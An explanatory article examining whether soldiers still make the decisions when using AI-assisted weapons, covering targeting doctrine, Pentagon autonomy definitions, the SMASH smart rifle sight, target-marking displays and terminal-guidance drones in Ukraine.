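# Human control of AI-assisted weapons: do soldiers still make the decisions?

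## What an AI-assisted weapon does and what its user decides

An AI-assisted weapon uses software to help find, identify, follow or hit a target. The software may be inside the weapon, as in a drone that steers itself onto a vehicle at the end of its flight. It may also run in a headquarters, where it sorts intelligence and proposes targets to an officer. Programs of this second kind are called decision-support systems, and they don't fire weapons. As an essay in the American magazine Providence explains, "AI" here mostly means statistical prediction: a program trained on many pictures of tanks returns a probability that a new picture shows a tank.

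Armed forces often describe these systems as extensions of the soldier, with the machine aiming, guiding or searching and a person deciding. Anthony King takes a related view in a book on AI and war, arguing that AI augments warfare but does not automate it. A reviewer on the site of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that when software produces targets fast enough, the person is reduced to approving what the software has already picked. Both could be right about different systems. Telling which description fits a given weapon requires knowing what decisions an attack involves.

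### Five decisions in one strike

Armies break an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle. For targets that appear during an operation, American forces use six steps, which the U.S. Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*, calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence is commonly nicknamed the "kill chain".

Suppose a surveillance drone is circling behind a front line and its camera passes over a truck on a farm road. In the "find" step, an analyst or an image-recognition program notices the truck and marks it for a closer look. In the "fix" step, the crew establishes exactly where the truck is and what it is. In a national comment attached to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy places positive identification in this step for unplanned targets like this one. "Track" means keeping the camera on the truck as it goes under trees and past other trucks,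 so that any later strike hits the truck that was identified.

The "target" step is mostly staff work. Officers choose a weapon, check the surroundings against the no-strike list (things that law or policy protects), estimate who else the blast would reach, and seek approval from whoever has the authority to give it. In the "engage" step, the weapon is launched and travels to the truck. In the "assess" step, the crew uses the drone to look at the truck again and works out whether a second strike is needed.

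Planners choose many targets before a mission, so the person who flies it may have had no part in deciding what to hit. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where there is not. It also warns against assuming that planned targets are stationary. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, takes the routine case of an F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound and asks what the operator's role in that attack really is. A human is in the cockpit, but planners selected the compound, and the situation on the ground may have changed since then.

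Software can do a good deal of the work in all six steps. The decisions buried in them are fewer, and different people, or a person and a machine, can make them at different times:

1. What counts as a target. Somebody rules that the enemy's supply trucks do and farmers' trucks do not, usually long before the drone takes off.
2. Whether this object is one. The truck on the track may be carrying shells or potatoes.
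3. Whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. There is a house beside the track, and perhaps a family in it.
4. When to fire: now, or after the truck has passed the house.
5. Whether to stop. The missile is in the air and a child climbs down from the cab.

The user of an AI-assisted weapon can decide what counts as a target without judging whether a particular object is one. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a Russian drone had been programmed by its operators to destroy propane tanks at a gas station in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. The drone flew with no link to any operator, failed to clear a building, and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. The operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". Nobody was watching when the drone applied that category to the place in front of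 it, so nobody could take the people nearby into account.

The law of armed conflict attaches duties to these decisions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions spells out the three that matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

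All three depend on someone's judgment. "Excessive" has no unit of measurement, and what is "feasible" depends on the time and place. A program can estimate how many people are in the house by the track, but deciding whether hitting the truck would justify their deaths takes judgment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that heavy reliance on computational models displaces the contextual, qualitative judgment that a lawful proportionality decision needs. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, had similarly warned that decision-support tools may turn proportionality into arithmetic, though it also accepts that they can help protect civilians and prevent violations of the law.

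A camera may sometimes be enough for distinction (telling military targets from civilians) at sea or in the air, but distinction is harder on a street. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching at the roadside, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The child may look nearly the same on camera in each case. Soldiers who manage to tell these cases apart do so by inferring what the child is trying to do.

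### What the official classes and the loop labels leave out

The most widely cited definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The White House ordered the department to update the directive in June 2026.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

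A weapon thus counts as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if a person keeps control of the choice of target. Everything else can be automatic. The glossary lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform automatically: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones selected, "timing of when to fire", and homing in on the target at the end. So such a weapon can choose when to fire, and can largely identify the truck as a military truck by itself.

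Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends largely on what "specific target group" means. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of target does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. A weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of that model would therefore count as autonomous, as would the drone at the gas station if its operators did give it only a category of target.

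The directive is still unclear about targets that scatter after a commander selects them as a group. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A commander did select the formation, but it no longer exists as a group. If the drones hunted for single tanks in the area, they would be judging which ones had been part of it.

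The classes also depend as much on how an army uses a weapon as on what the weapon can do. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius which, according to Just Security, can carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. The same drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on a rule that somebody could change without changing the hardware. Similarly, fire-and-forget missiles look for their target after launch, but they count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures about where and when to launch them. These procedures are meant to make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

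Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a loop. The term is imprecise, but *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article, says it generally means a decision-making process. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out the usual scheme. A person is in the loop when the weapon delivers force only on a human command, and on the loop when the weapon acts by itself but a person can override it. A person is off the loop, or out of it, when the weapon needs no human input and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these categories to the Pentagon's terms. A person is in the loop with semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop with operator-supervised weapons, and out of the loop with fully autonomous weapons.

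| Class in the directive | Usual loop label | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Activates the weapon, watches, and can end an engagement |
| Autonomous without supervision | Off (or out of) the loop | Activates the weapon |

The match is rough. If an operator sends a semi-autonomous munition against a formation of ten tanks, the munition may select which one it hits, so nobody has approved that particular strike. A bigger problem is that "in the loop" means a person did something but doesn't specify what. Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, switches on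 its own radar, detects the aircraft and computes the best path to it. The pilot is in the loop if that means choosing to attack that aircraft, but not if it means steering the missile.

An officer at a desk may instead use a program that gathers phone records, images and location data, then lists the people or buildings that look like military targets. The officer reads and approves the entries one by one. Nothing happens without that approval, so by the usual definition the officer is in the loop as much as the pilot is. But unlike the pilot, who judged that the aircraft was an enemy, the officer only let the software's judgment stand. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes a warning that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any, however much control the system offers on paper.

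It is not clear that the program behind the list fits any of the official classes. The directive covers weapon systems, and *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, observes that people still read its definition as referring to the flying weapon itself. The paper argues that software which picks targets and assigns weapons to them can meet the directive's test for autonomy as well as any drone, and proposes widening the definition to include it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* disputes the assumption that such software is harmless because it only assists. The article finds that the tools are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, so much so that they could squeeze people out of decisions that carry legal weight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the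 British Parliament, the ethicist Enemark similarly criticizes officials for taking comfort in the phrase "not fully autonomous". Many of a weapon's functions can be automated, one at a time, without the weapon becoming fully autonomous.

### The prosthetic idea, and how to test it

The claim that these weapons extend the soldier is usually stated imprecisely. Motors and sensors may control an artificial hand's grip, partly automatically, but we still say the wearer picked up the cup, because the wearer decided to and the hand carried out that decision. A weapon is prosthetic in this sense when its automated functions carry out a decision its user has already made.

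*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) distinguishes a machine that makes a moral decision from one that carries out a decision people made earlier. Its example is a torpedo, which steers itself after leaving the ship but only carries out a decision to attack that people made before launch. This seems right, and it means a person can decide to attack without controlling the weapon at the moment of impact, just as a soldier who fires a bullet doesn't steer it.

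The same work places real systems on a spectrum between the two poles. A system stays at the human end only if people make all the moral decisions, which excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of such a decision. A missile that corrects its course toward an aircraft the pilot has chosen easily meets this condition. A drone that searches a district for vehicles resembling those in its training data does not obviously meet it, since the result of the search determines who dies. The operator decided something before launch, but people who call the drone an extension of the soldier tend to skip the question of whether that was enough to make the attack the operator's own.

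Four questions help to show whether soldiers still make the decisions when they use a particular weapon: who chose the target, what that person knew, how much time there was, and whether anyone could have stopped the attack. These questions are a practical way to check for what diplomats and lawyers call meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to be their decision.

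A person may choose the target by picking out one truck, or may name a kind of truck and send a machine to look for it. A program may also choose the target, with a person approving the choice afterwards. The person's information can be anything from live video of the truck to a line in a list with a score next to it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control* says that people whom a system gives too little time or information were never in control, and that the design is at fault. It compares them to a driver whose self-driving car suddenly returns control in difficult traffic.

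Human control depends on two periods of time. The first is the time the person has to take in the information and decide, which must be long enough for both, a condition that *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) draws from earlier definitions of human control. The second is the time between the decision and its effect. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) points out that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and on what might change meanwhile. Very little changes in the second or so that a rifle bullet takes, but the swarm sent after the tanks took long enough for the formation to break up.

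To stop an attack, an operator needs a radio link, which jamming can cut, and a picture of what is happening, without which there is no reason to intervene. Having the power to stop an attack also does not by itself show that a person made the decision. The desk officer can prevent every strike on the list by saying no, while the pilot's missile takes over once released, yet the pilot has more clearly made the decision.

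A person can also have the information, the time and the means to approve an attack, yet still decide little. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A recorded approval therefore does not by itself prove that anyone judged the target.

None of the four questions measures whether the decision was good. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire. The fire went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The decision was entirely human, made by an experienced leader whose sources agreed, and Ramos immediately reported it to the commander and took responsibility.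 Ramos thinks that software able to combine the sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still would not let software give the order in close ground combat.

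## Rifle sights that choose the moment of firing

SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, may work more like an artificial limb than any other weapon in service. The soldier points the rifle, marks a target and holds the trigger. The rifle fires only when the sight's computer calculates that the bullet will hit. Michal Mor and Avshalom Ehrlich, who had worked together on missiles at the arms company Rafael, founded Smart Shooter in 2011. In *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, Mor told Globes that Israel could put a missile through a window in Iran, but its infantry had nothing that precise at a hundred metres.

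### How the sight times a shot

The sight holds a camera and a small computer, weighs 740 grams and clips onto an ordinary assault rifle. The soldier looks through clear glass with no magnification. Software searches the camera's picture for possible targets. According to the defence publication Janes, it draws a box around one in the soldier's view. The soldier locks on with a switch near the front hand. Smart Shooter's sales brochure *SMASH 3000* (2026) lists the steps as aim, suggest, lock, squeeze the trigger and fire.

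After the shooter squeezes the trigger, the computer tracks the target and delays the shot until the barrel is correctly aimed. The company's patent, Ehrlich (2018), *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm*, describes how the computer calculates a zone inside the target's outline, and the rifle can fire once the aiming mark enters it. The zone changes size with the chance of a hit, which the computer can work out from the target's size, distance and speed and from how much the barrel is shaking.

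The sight must also aim ahead of moving targets. A bullet averaging 800 metres a second takes an eighth of a second to travel 100 metres. A drone crossing at 15 metres a second moves almost two metres in that time, so a shot aimed straight at it would pass behind. The patent describes measuring the movement of both target and barrel against fixed objects in the picture, such as trees and buildings. Mor told Globes that the Israeli army's request for help against incendiary balloons from Gaza forced significant changes to the system. Part of the reason may be that the balloons were seen against the sky, where there are no trees or buildings to measure against.

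Shooters can unlock the system and fire at will, according to Scott Thompson, who runs the company's American business (Schogol, 2025, *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones*). Ehrlich's original application, published in 2014 under the same title, suggests other ways to bypass the system, such as pressing the trigger harder or faster.

Other companies have built similar weapons. A reporter who tried the American TrackingPoint rifle for Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter* tagged a target with a button, held the trigger down and moved the crosshairs toward the tag. The rifle fired when the crosshairs reached the tag. AimLock, another American system, goes further by using motors to point the barrel, whereas a soldier using SMASH on a hand-held rifle points it by hand. The U.S. Army wrote that AimLock "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop", although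 a person must still pull the trigger.

### Who has bought it, and how often it hits

Armies have bought SMASH mainly to shoot down small drones. Britain ordered 225 sights for £4.6 million in 2023, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*. In March 2026, a Pentagon counter-drone task force bought 210 sights to defend bases and infrastructure in the United States. The $6.1 million price also covered one anti-drone system from another company, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*.

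The US Army placed a $10.7 million order for the sights in 2026, but neither the army nor the company would tell Schogol (2026), in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*, how many it covers. At the British price of about $26,000 each, that would buy roughly 400, or fewer after subtracting the cost of support services. The Marine Corps has also kept its numbers secret, but Schogol reported in *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles with anti-drone smart scope* that Marines bound for the region trained with the sight aboard ship in April 2026.

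The largest deal, a three-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $150 million, came in September 2026. It does not oblige the Pentagon to buy any particular quantity, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026). Smart Shooter says American forces already use thousands of its sights, and Mor said in March that it had customers in 25 countries. The newest customer is an unnamed European NATO member, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*.

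The same sight also works against people. Double-clicking a button switches it between ground targets and drones, and the brochure gives a daytime range of 300 metres against ground targets and 100 metres against drones. Mor described watching video, recorded through the sights, of young Israeli soldiers using them during the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, including a wounded soldier who held off a squad of attackers alone at a few dozen metres. A Marine Corps spokesman said the modified rifle could still engage "other/ground targets", so we can't infer from the counter-drone contracts how soldiers will use the sight.

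The hit rates in circulation come from the manufacturer. Its brochure shows "sample test results" for the first shot at a moving target 100 metres away, fired standing with the rifle unsupported. Trainees and experienced shooters both hit 80% of the time with SMASH, against 20% at most with an ordinary red-dot sight. If these results are reliable, the sight removes most of the advantage that training gives. But the brochure doesn't give the number of shooters or shots.

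Smart Shooter also reports a Dutch army trial in Austria, held over two days of harsh weather at ranges of up to 200 metres. According to the company's account in Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials*, soldiers hit all 67 drones with up to three shots each, which does not mean that every shot hit. If every shot had the same independent chance of hitting, a sight that hit half the time would hit all 67 drones in fewer than one such trial in 7,000. At 80% a shot, it would do so in a little more than half of trials. The Dutch result is therefore consistent with the brochure's figure, but both claims come from the same company, so their agreement is limited evidence.

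Armies have better data but don't appear to have published it. The US Army fired thousands of rounds in tests of an earlier model at Aberdeen Proving Ground, as Ball (2020) reported in *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army*. Jamieson, a researcher, told Motherboard that people won't disclose how reliable automatic target detection is because "that's sensitive information". Jamieson and other researchers instead set out to tell designers how reliable it would have to be before it helped a soldier. Even if published, hit rates wouldn't show this, since a sight can hit 80% of the time whether or not the soldier has locked on to the right person.

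### What the soldier decides

The soldier chooses the target by spotting a drone and locking on to it, then squeezes the trigger, and the computer times the shot. The Pentagon's directive allows this in a semi-autonomous weapon. Mor likewise says that SMASH "is not an autonomous system", because the shooter still has to pull the trigger.

The exact moment of firing can matter a great deal when the target is a person, but with a drone it hardly matters except for where the bullet comes down. If a soldier locks on to someone walking down a street and squeezes the trigger, two seconds might pass before the barrel lines up. (The two seconds are an assumption; the real wait depends on how steadily the soldier aims.) At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the person covers 2.8 metres in that time, which could be the distance from an empty stretch of pavement to a doorway where a family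 is standing. While the bullet travels 100 metres, the person moves only another 18 centimetres.

A soldier with an ordinary rifle judges the scene almost at the moment of the shot, but with SMASH that judgment could be two seconds old unless the soldier keeps watching and judging. The soldier can do this because the glass stays clear and the rifle has to stay pointed at the target. But the sight doesn't magnify. At 300 metres a standing adult looks smaller than the full moon, which is probably big enough for the soldier to see somebody else walk into the line of fire but too small to see what the target is holding.

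A soldier who sees a reason not to fire after pulling the trigger should be able to cancel the shot by letting go. According to the trade publication American Security Today, the rifle fires only if it is lined up and "if the shooter is holding down the trigger". The brochure's list of steps doesn't mention releasing the trigger. Swinging the barrel away should also work, since the computer holds back shots that it calculates will miss.

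Neither works in the last quarter of a second or so before the shot, because people need about that long to react to something they see, and the soldier doesn't know exactly when the rifle will fire. If a child runs into the street a tenth of a second before the barrel lines up, the soldier will react too late. One claim in Ehrlich's patent describes adjusting the firing zone for movement that indicates "nearby non-targets", which might help, but companies patent many features they never build.

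Squeezing this trigger is closer to giving permission to fire than to firing, because the computer calculates when to take the shot. The decision still seems to be the soldier's, since the permission covers one target that the soldier can see, it lasts for seconds, and the soldier can withdraw it for nearly all of that time. SMASH does about as well as an automated weapon could on the four questions of who chose the target, what they knew, how much time they had and whether anyone could stop the attack.

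The hardest case for this view is shooting at a criminal who is hiding behind a hostage. Smart Shooter advertises this use on its website, telling shooters that the computer "makes the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". Timing is a large part of the moral decision here because the hostage is moving too. Human marksmen also miss, so a better-timed shot could well save the hostage's life. But the best moment to hit the target is not necessarily the safest moment for the hostage, and only the soldier can weigh one against the other.

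Small changes to the design would also change who chooses the target. Another claim in the patent describes a sight that automatically locks on to the nearest potential target after each shot. A soldier who kept the trigger down might then be shooting at someone the software had picked. It is again unclear whether any product does this. Smart Shooter does sell remote-controlled versions for jeeps, small robots and robotic dogs. An operator in a war room can fire these from a tablet, knowing only what the cameras show.

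### Marking targets in the soldier's view

The sight also draws a box around a possible target. Thompson told Schogol that the user identifies the target "independently or using the detection system guidance". The box helps with aiming if the soldier has already recognized an enemy, but if the soldier looks at someone because of the box, it may be helping the soldier decide who the enemy is.

Headsets could give this second kind of help without modifying the rifle. The American arms company Anduril announced one, EagleEye, in October 2025. Such a headset can mark people or objects in front of the soldier, who then aims and fires as usual. Because it affects what the soldier believes, its mistakes differ from those of a device that steadies the shot. If SMASH miscalculates, the bullet misses or leaves late, but the soldier still knows what they were trying to do. If a display marks a farmer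 as a gunman, the soldier may shoot the farmer deliberately and accurately, and nothing about the trigger or the timing will prevent it.

In the MIT Technology Review article *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, Holland Michel (2023) imagines a soldier on a rooftop covering teammates as they cross open ground. A red box appears in the gunsight around a figure in a window. The soldier can't see the figure clearly, but the system has been right before, so the soldier aims at the box. Holland Michel later asks readers to suppose that the figure was a child.

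The soldier in this story made the decision and could have held fire, but knew nothing about the figure apart from the box. A box usually means only that the software found something shaped like a person. Whether that person is hostile depends on what they intend, which a camera often can't show, as in Ramos's example of the child at the roadside.

How a sight displays a target can therefore matter as much as whether it detects one. The law professor Rebecca Crootof told Holland Michel that red dots on a screen have a different subconscious implication from little happy faces. In demonstration videos for the gunsights of Smart Shooter and another Israeli company, Elbit, the boxes marking targets are red.

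The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took more care in a project called URSA, in which robots and drones looked for ambushes ahead of a platoon. On the recommendation of its ethics and law advisers, the software labelled people only as "persons of interest", never as threats. DARPA also dropped its early plan to have the software work out people's intentions. It had first pictured a device on each soldier's wrist, but the advisers thought nobody under fire would stop to double-check a screen. The engineers instead built a system for a dedicated operator well behind the fighting.

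URSA was a research project. Gunsights have got further into service than the other systems that mark targets for soldiers, and some show targets found by other systems. Rafael has sold the Israeli army a network called Fire Weaver, which finds enemy positions, works out which unit is best placed to shoot and puts a crosshair on the target in that unit's sights. In one company video, the person's role is to press "Approve" or "Abort". SMASH 3000 can also connect to battle management systems for what the brochure calls target handoff. The soldier may then be aiming at something that neither they nor their sight found.

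Telling soldiers to distrust the box can also be dangerous. If the figure in the window really is a sniper, a moment's doubt could get one of the soldiers crossing below killed. A good system will usually be right, so soldiers will learn to trust it, and it would be odd to blame them for that. Mor told Globes that under fire it is "extremely difficult" to determine "who the real threat is", and that algorithms will do more where soldiers can't process everything in time, though human judgment will remain essential. A sight that identified threats well would save the lives of both soldiers and people they might otherwise shoot by mistake, but it would also be making a judgment that SMASH, when used as an aiming aid, leaves to the soldier.

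## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after the pilot loses the link

A soldier using SMASH can call off a shot until a fraction of a second before the rifle fires. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine may lose that option many seconds before impact, because the enemy is trying to jam the radio link used to fly the drone. Drone makers have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone onto a target the pilot has already chosen.

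### Why the link tends to fail near the target

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters carrying explosives. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target. CSIS, the Washington institute that published *Defining Autonomy*, wrote in mid-2026 that one strike takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

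A drone crew's work is wasted if the link fails. A jammer broadcasts so strongly on the drone's frequencies that the drone can't pick out the pilot's signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes Russian jammers that run on large generators and cover wide areas, and portable ones that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around something valuable. A drone can therefore fly for kilometres with good video and lose it just short of the vehicle it was sent to hit.

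Hills and buildings also block the signal when a drone drops low to attack. Even when the link works, the video may arrive two to three seconds late, according to CSIS. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves roughly 30 to 40 metres in that time.

A jammer beside the target can defeat a drone that needs its pilot for the whole flight, but it is nearly useless against one that can fly the last few hundred metres alone. This is a strong motive for autonomy, whether or not software makes better decisions than people.

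### How the drone holds on to its target

Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target in the video, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. From that point the drone flies itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust its path slightly, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank.

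The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes a competing module called TFL-1, which consists of a camera and a small computer board. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch and a red square closed around a moving truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

In its simplest form, a lock is a patch of the picture. The software searches each new video frame for the area that best matches the patch from the frame before. At 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour moves only half a metre between frames, so the software doesn't have to search far. If the patch drifts left of where it should be, the drone turns left. The target looks larger as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating the patch.

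The software can do all this without identifying the target. Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, can lock onto and follow a moving object that stands out from its background, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. It doesn't classify the object. The pilot has to recognize it as a military truck, which is a good reason to regard the drone as a prosthetic weapon.

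### A cable also defeats jamming

Some drones instead unreel a thin glass fibre as they fly. The video and the pilot's commands travel through it as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. Unless the fibre breaks, the pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at any point.

The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that both armies had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. The number of drones flying on cables was still growing in August 2026, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). The cable works behind hills that block radio signals, but its weight means the drone can carry less explosive and has a shorter flight.

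An army facing jamming can therefore keep the pilot's power to call off an attack if it accepts a drone that carries less and flies for less time. That may be a serious drawback for a pilot who wants to hit something far away with a large charge.

### How much terminal guidance helps

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's March 2025 study, which found that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a successful strike takes an average of 1.3 drones at a 75% success rate and about eight at 12%.

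But the hit rates come from CSIS interviews with people in Ukrainian military organizations and companies, not from a controlled trial, and some of those companies sell drones or guidance systems. Highly skilled pilots told CSIS that they succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so their improvement may be closer to double than to fourfold. Less experienced pilots, who can learn the automatic functions in under a day, probably benefit most.

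A successful strike may also be imprecise. Ukrainian operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means it hits the tank or trench but not its weakest point. The VGI-9 might disable a tank without destroying it.

Newer figures are no more independent. The companies behind one drone fitted with TFL-1 claim two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. RBC-Ukraine, citing a report in Le Monde, says the first ten test launches all hit their targets. A module with a 75% hit rate would hit all ten targets in only about one in eighteen such tests. Either TFL-1 has a higher hit rate than that or the test conditions were easy.

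The module is cheap. CSIS put its price at $50 to $100, and DroneXL (2026) gives about $70 for October 2025. A complete Vyriy-10 drone with the module cost 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $400, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

The number of drones with terminal guidance is less clear. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In September 2025, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, expected most drones at the front to have such systems within six to nine months.

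Reports from 2026 disagree about how common terminal guidance has become. DroneXL describes it as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, whereas Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones have some AI but most are "only as effective as their human pilot". Janes reported that manufacturers began delivering 50,000 German-funded Shrike drones with terminal guidance in July 2026. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and at 200,000 a month the order would last about a week.

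Russia has also moved past small trials. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic terminal guidance, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

### Twenty seconds in which nobody can call off the attack

TFL-1 guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. If the link failed just as the pilot locked on at 500 metres, a drone flying at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) would fly for another 20 seconds, and nobody could stop it.

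The time can be shorter or longer. If the only jammer protects a radius of 250 metres around the target, the pilot keeps the link for the first ten seconds. Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can lock on from a kilometre away, which would mean 40 seconds. If the target is a truck driving away at 15 metres a second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres would take 50 seconds to reach it, because it gains only ten metres each second.

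A soldier in a trench could drop their rifle and raise their hands in far less than 20 seconds. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking someone who is clearly surrendering, and a pilot with a working link could see the gesture and steer away. The tracking software only picks out the part of the picture that best matches what it was following before, and a man with his arms up probably still matches. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the surrender, so a soldier in that position may have only a drone's camera to signal to.

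Civilians can also arrive after the pilot locks on to a target. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 280 metres in 20 seconds, so a drone locked on to an army truck on an empty road could hit it just as a family drives past.

The drone's lock may even move to a different object. If the targeted truck passes behind a house and a bus comes out the other side, software that follows contrast and movement could lock onto the bus. Nobody would have decided to attack the bus, so this would be a malfunction rather than a decision that somebody handed to the machine. Russia's Lancet-3 drones reportedly had glitches in their automatic lock, according to the Institute for the Study of War. TFL-1 has a mode tuned for armoured vehicles, which might keep a lock from moving from a tank to a car but would presumably help less in telling two similar tanks apart.

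Armies have long accepted weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell can spend more than half a minute in the air, and the crew that fires it often can't see the target. A drone pilot knows much more about the target, having chosen one object and seen it on live video seconds earlier. But if that object is a truck and it drives off, a shell would still land where the gunners aimed it, while the drone follows the truck, perhaps into a village. The pilot therefore decides what to hit without knowing where the drone will explode.

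Even so, terminal guidance seems to leave the main decision with the pilot, though the pilot loses the chance to change their mind. This matters more on a busy street, where a lot can change in twenty seconds, than in an empty field.

### When the software finds the target

The pilot's role shrinks if the software also proposes what to attack. Automatic target recognition searches the drone's video for the kinds of objects it was trained on and marks them for the pilot. CSIS found that its range had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

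This helps tired pilots and can expose some decoys. But many FPV drones send low-resolution analogue video, and Steckler reports that units have made the picture even worse to avoid detection. If the software marks a vehicle two kilometres away, the pilot may not be able to tell what it is. A pilot who approved the mark would then be relying on the software to identify the target, much like someone shooting at the red box around a figure in a window. The pilot can avoid this by flying closer before locking on, as long as the link lasts.

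ZIR's software recognizes infantry, tanks and artillery, but also minivans and civilian cars. Recognizing a civilian car could help a drone avoid it or attack it. The company's goal is a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself. According to CSIS, ZIR can already use an open-source autopilot to load a mission in which the drone finds and destroys targets inside a chosen zone without any communication. CSIS doesn't report that anyone has done this in combat.

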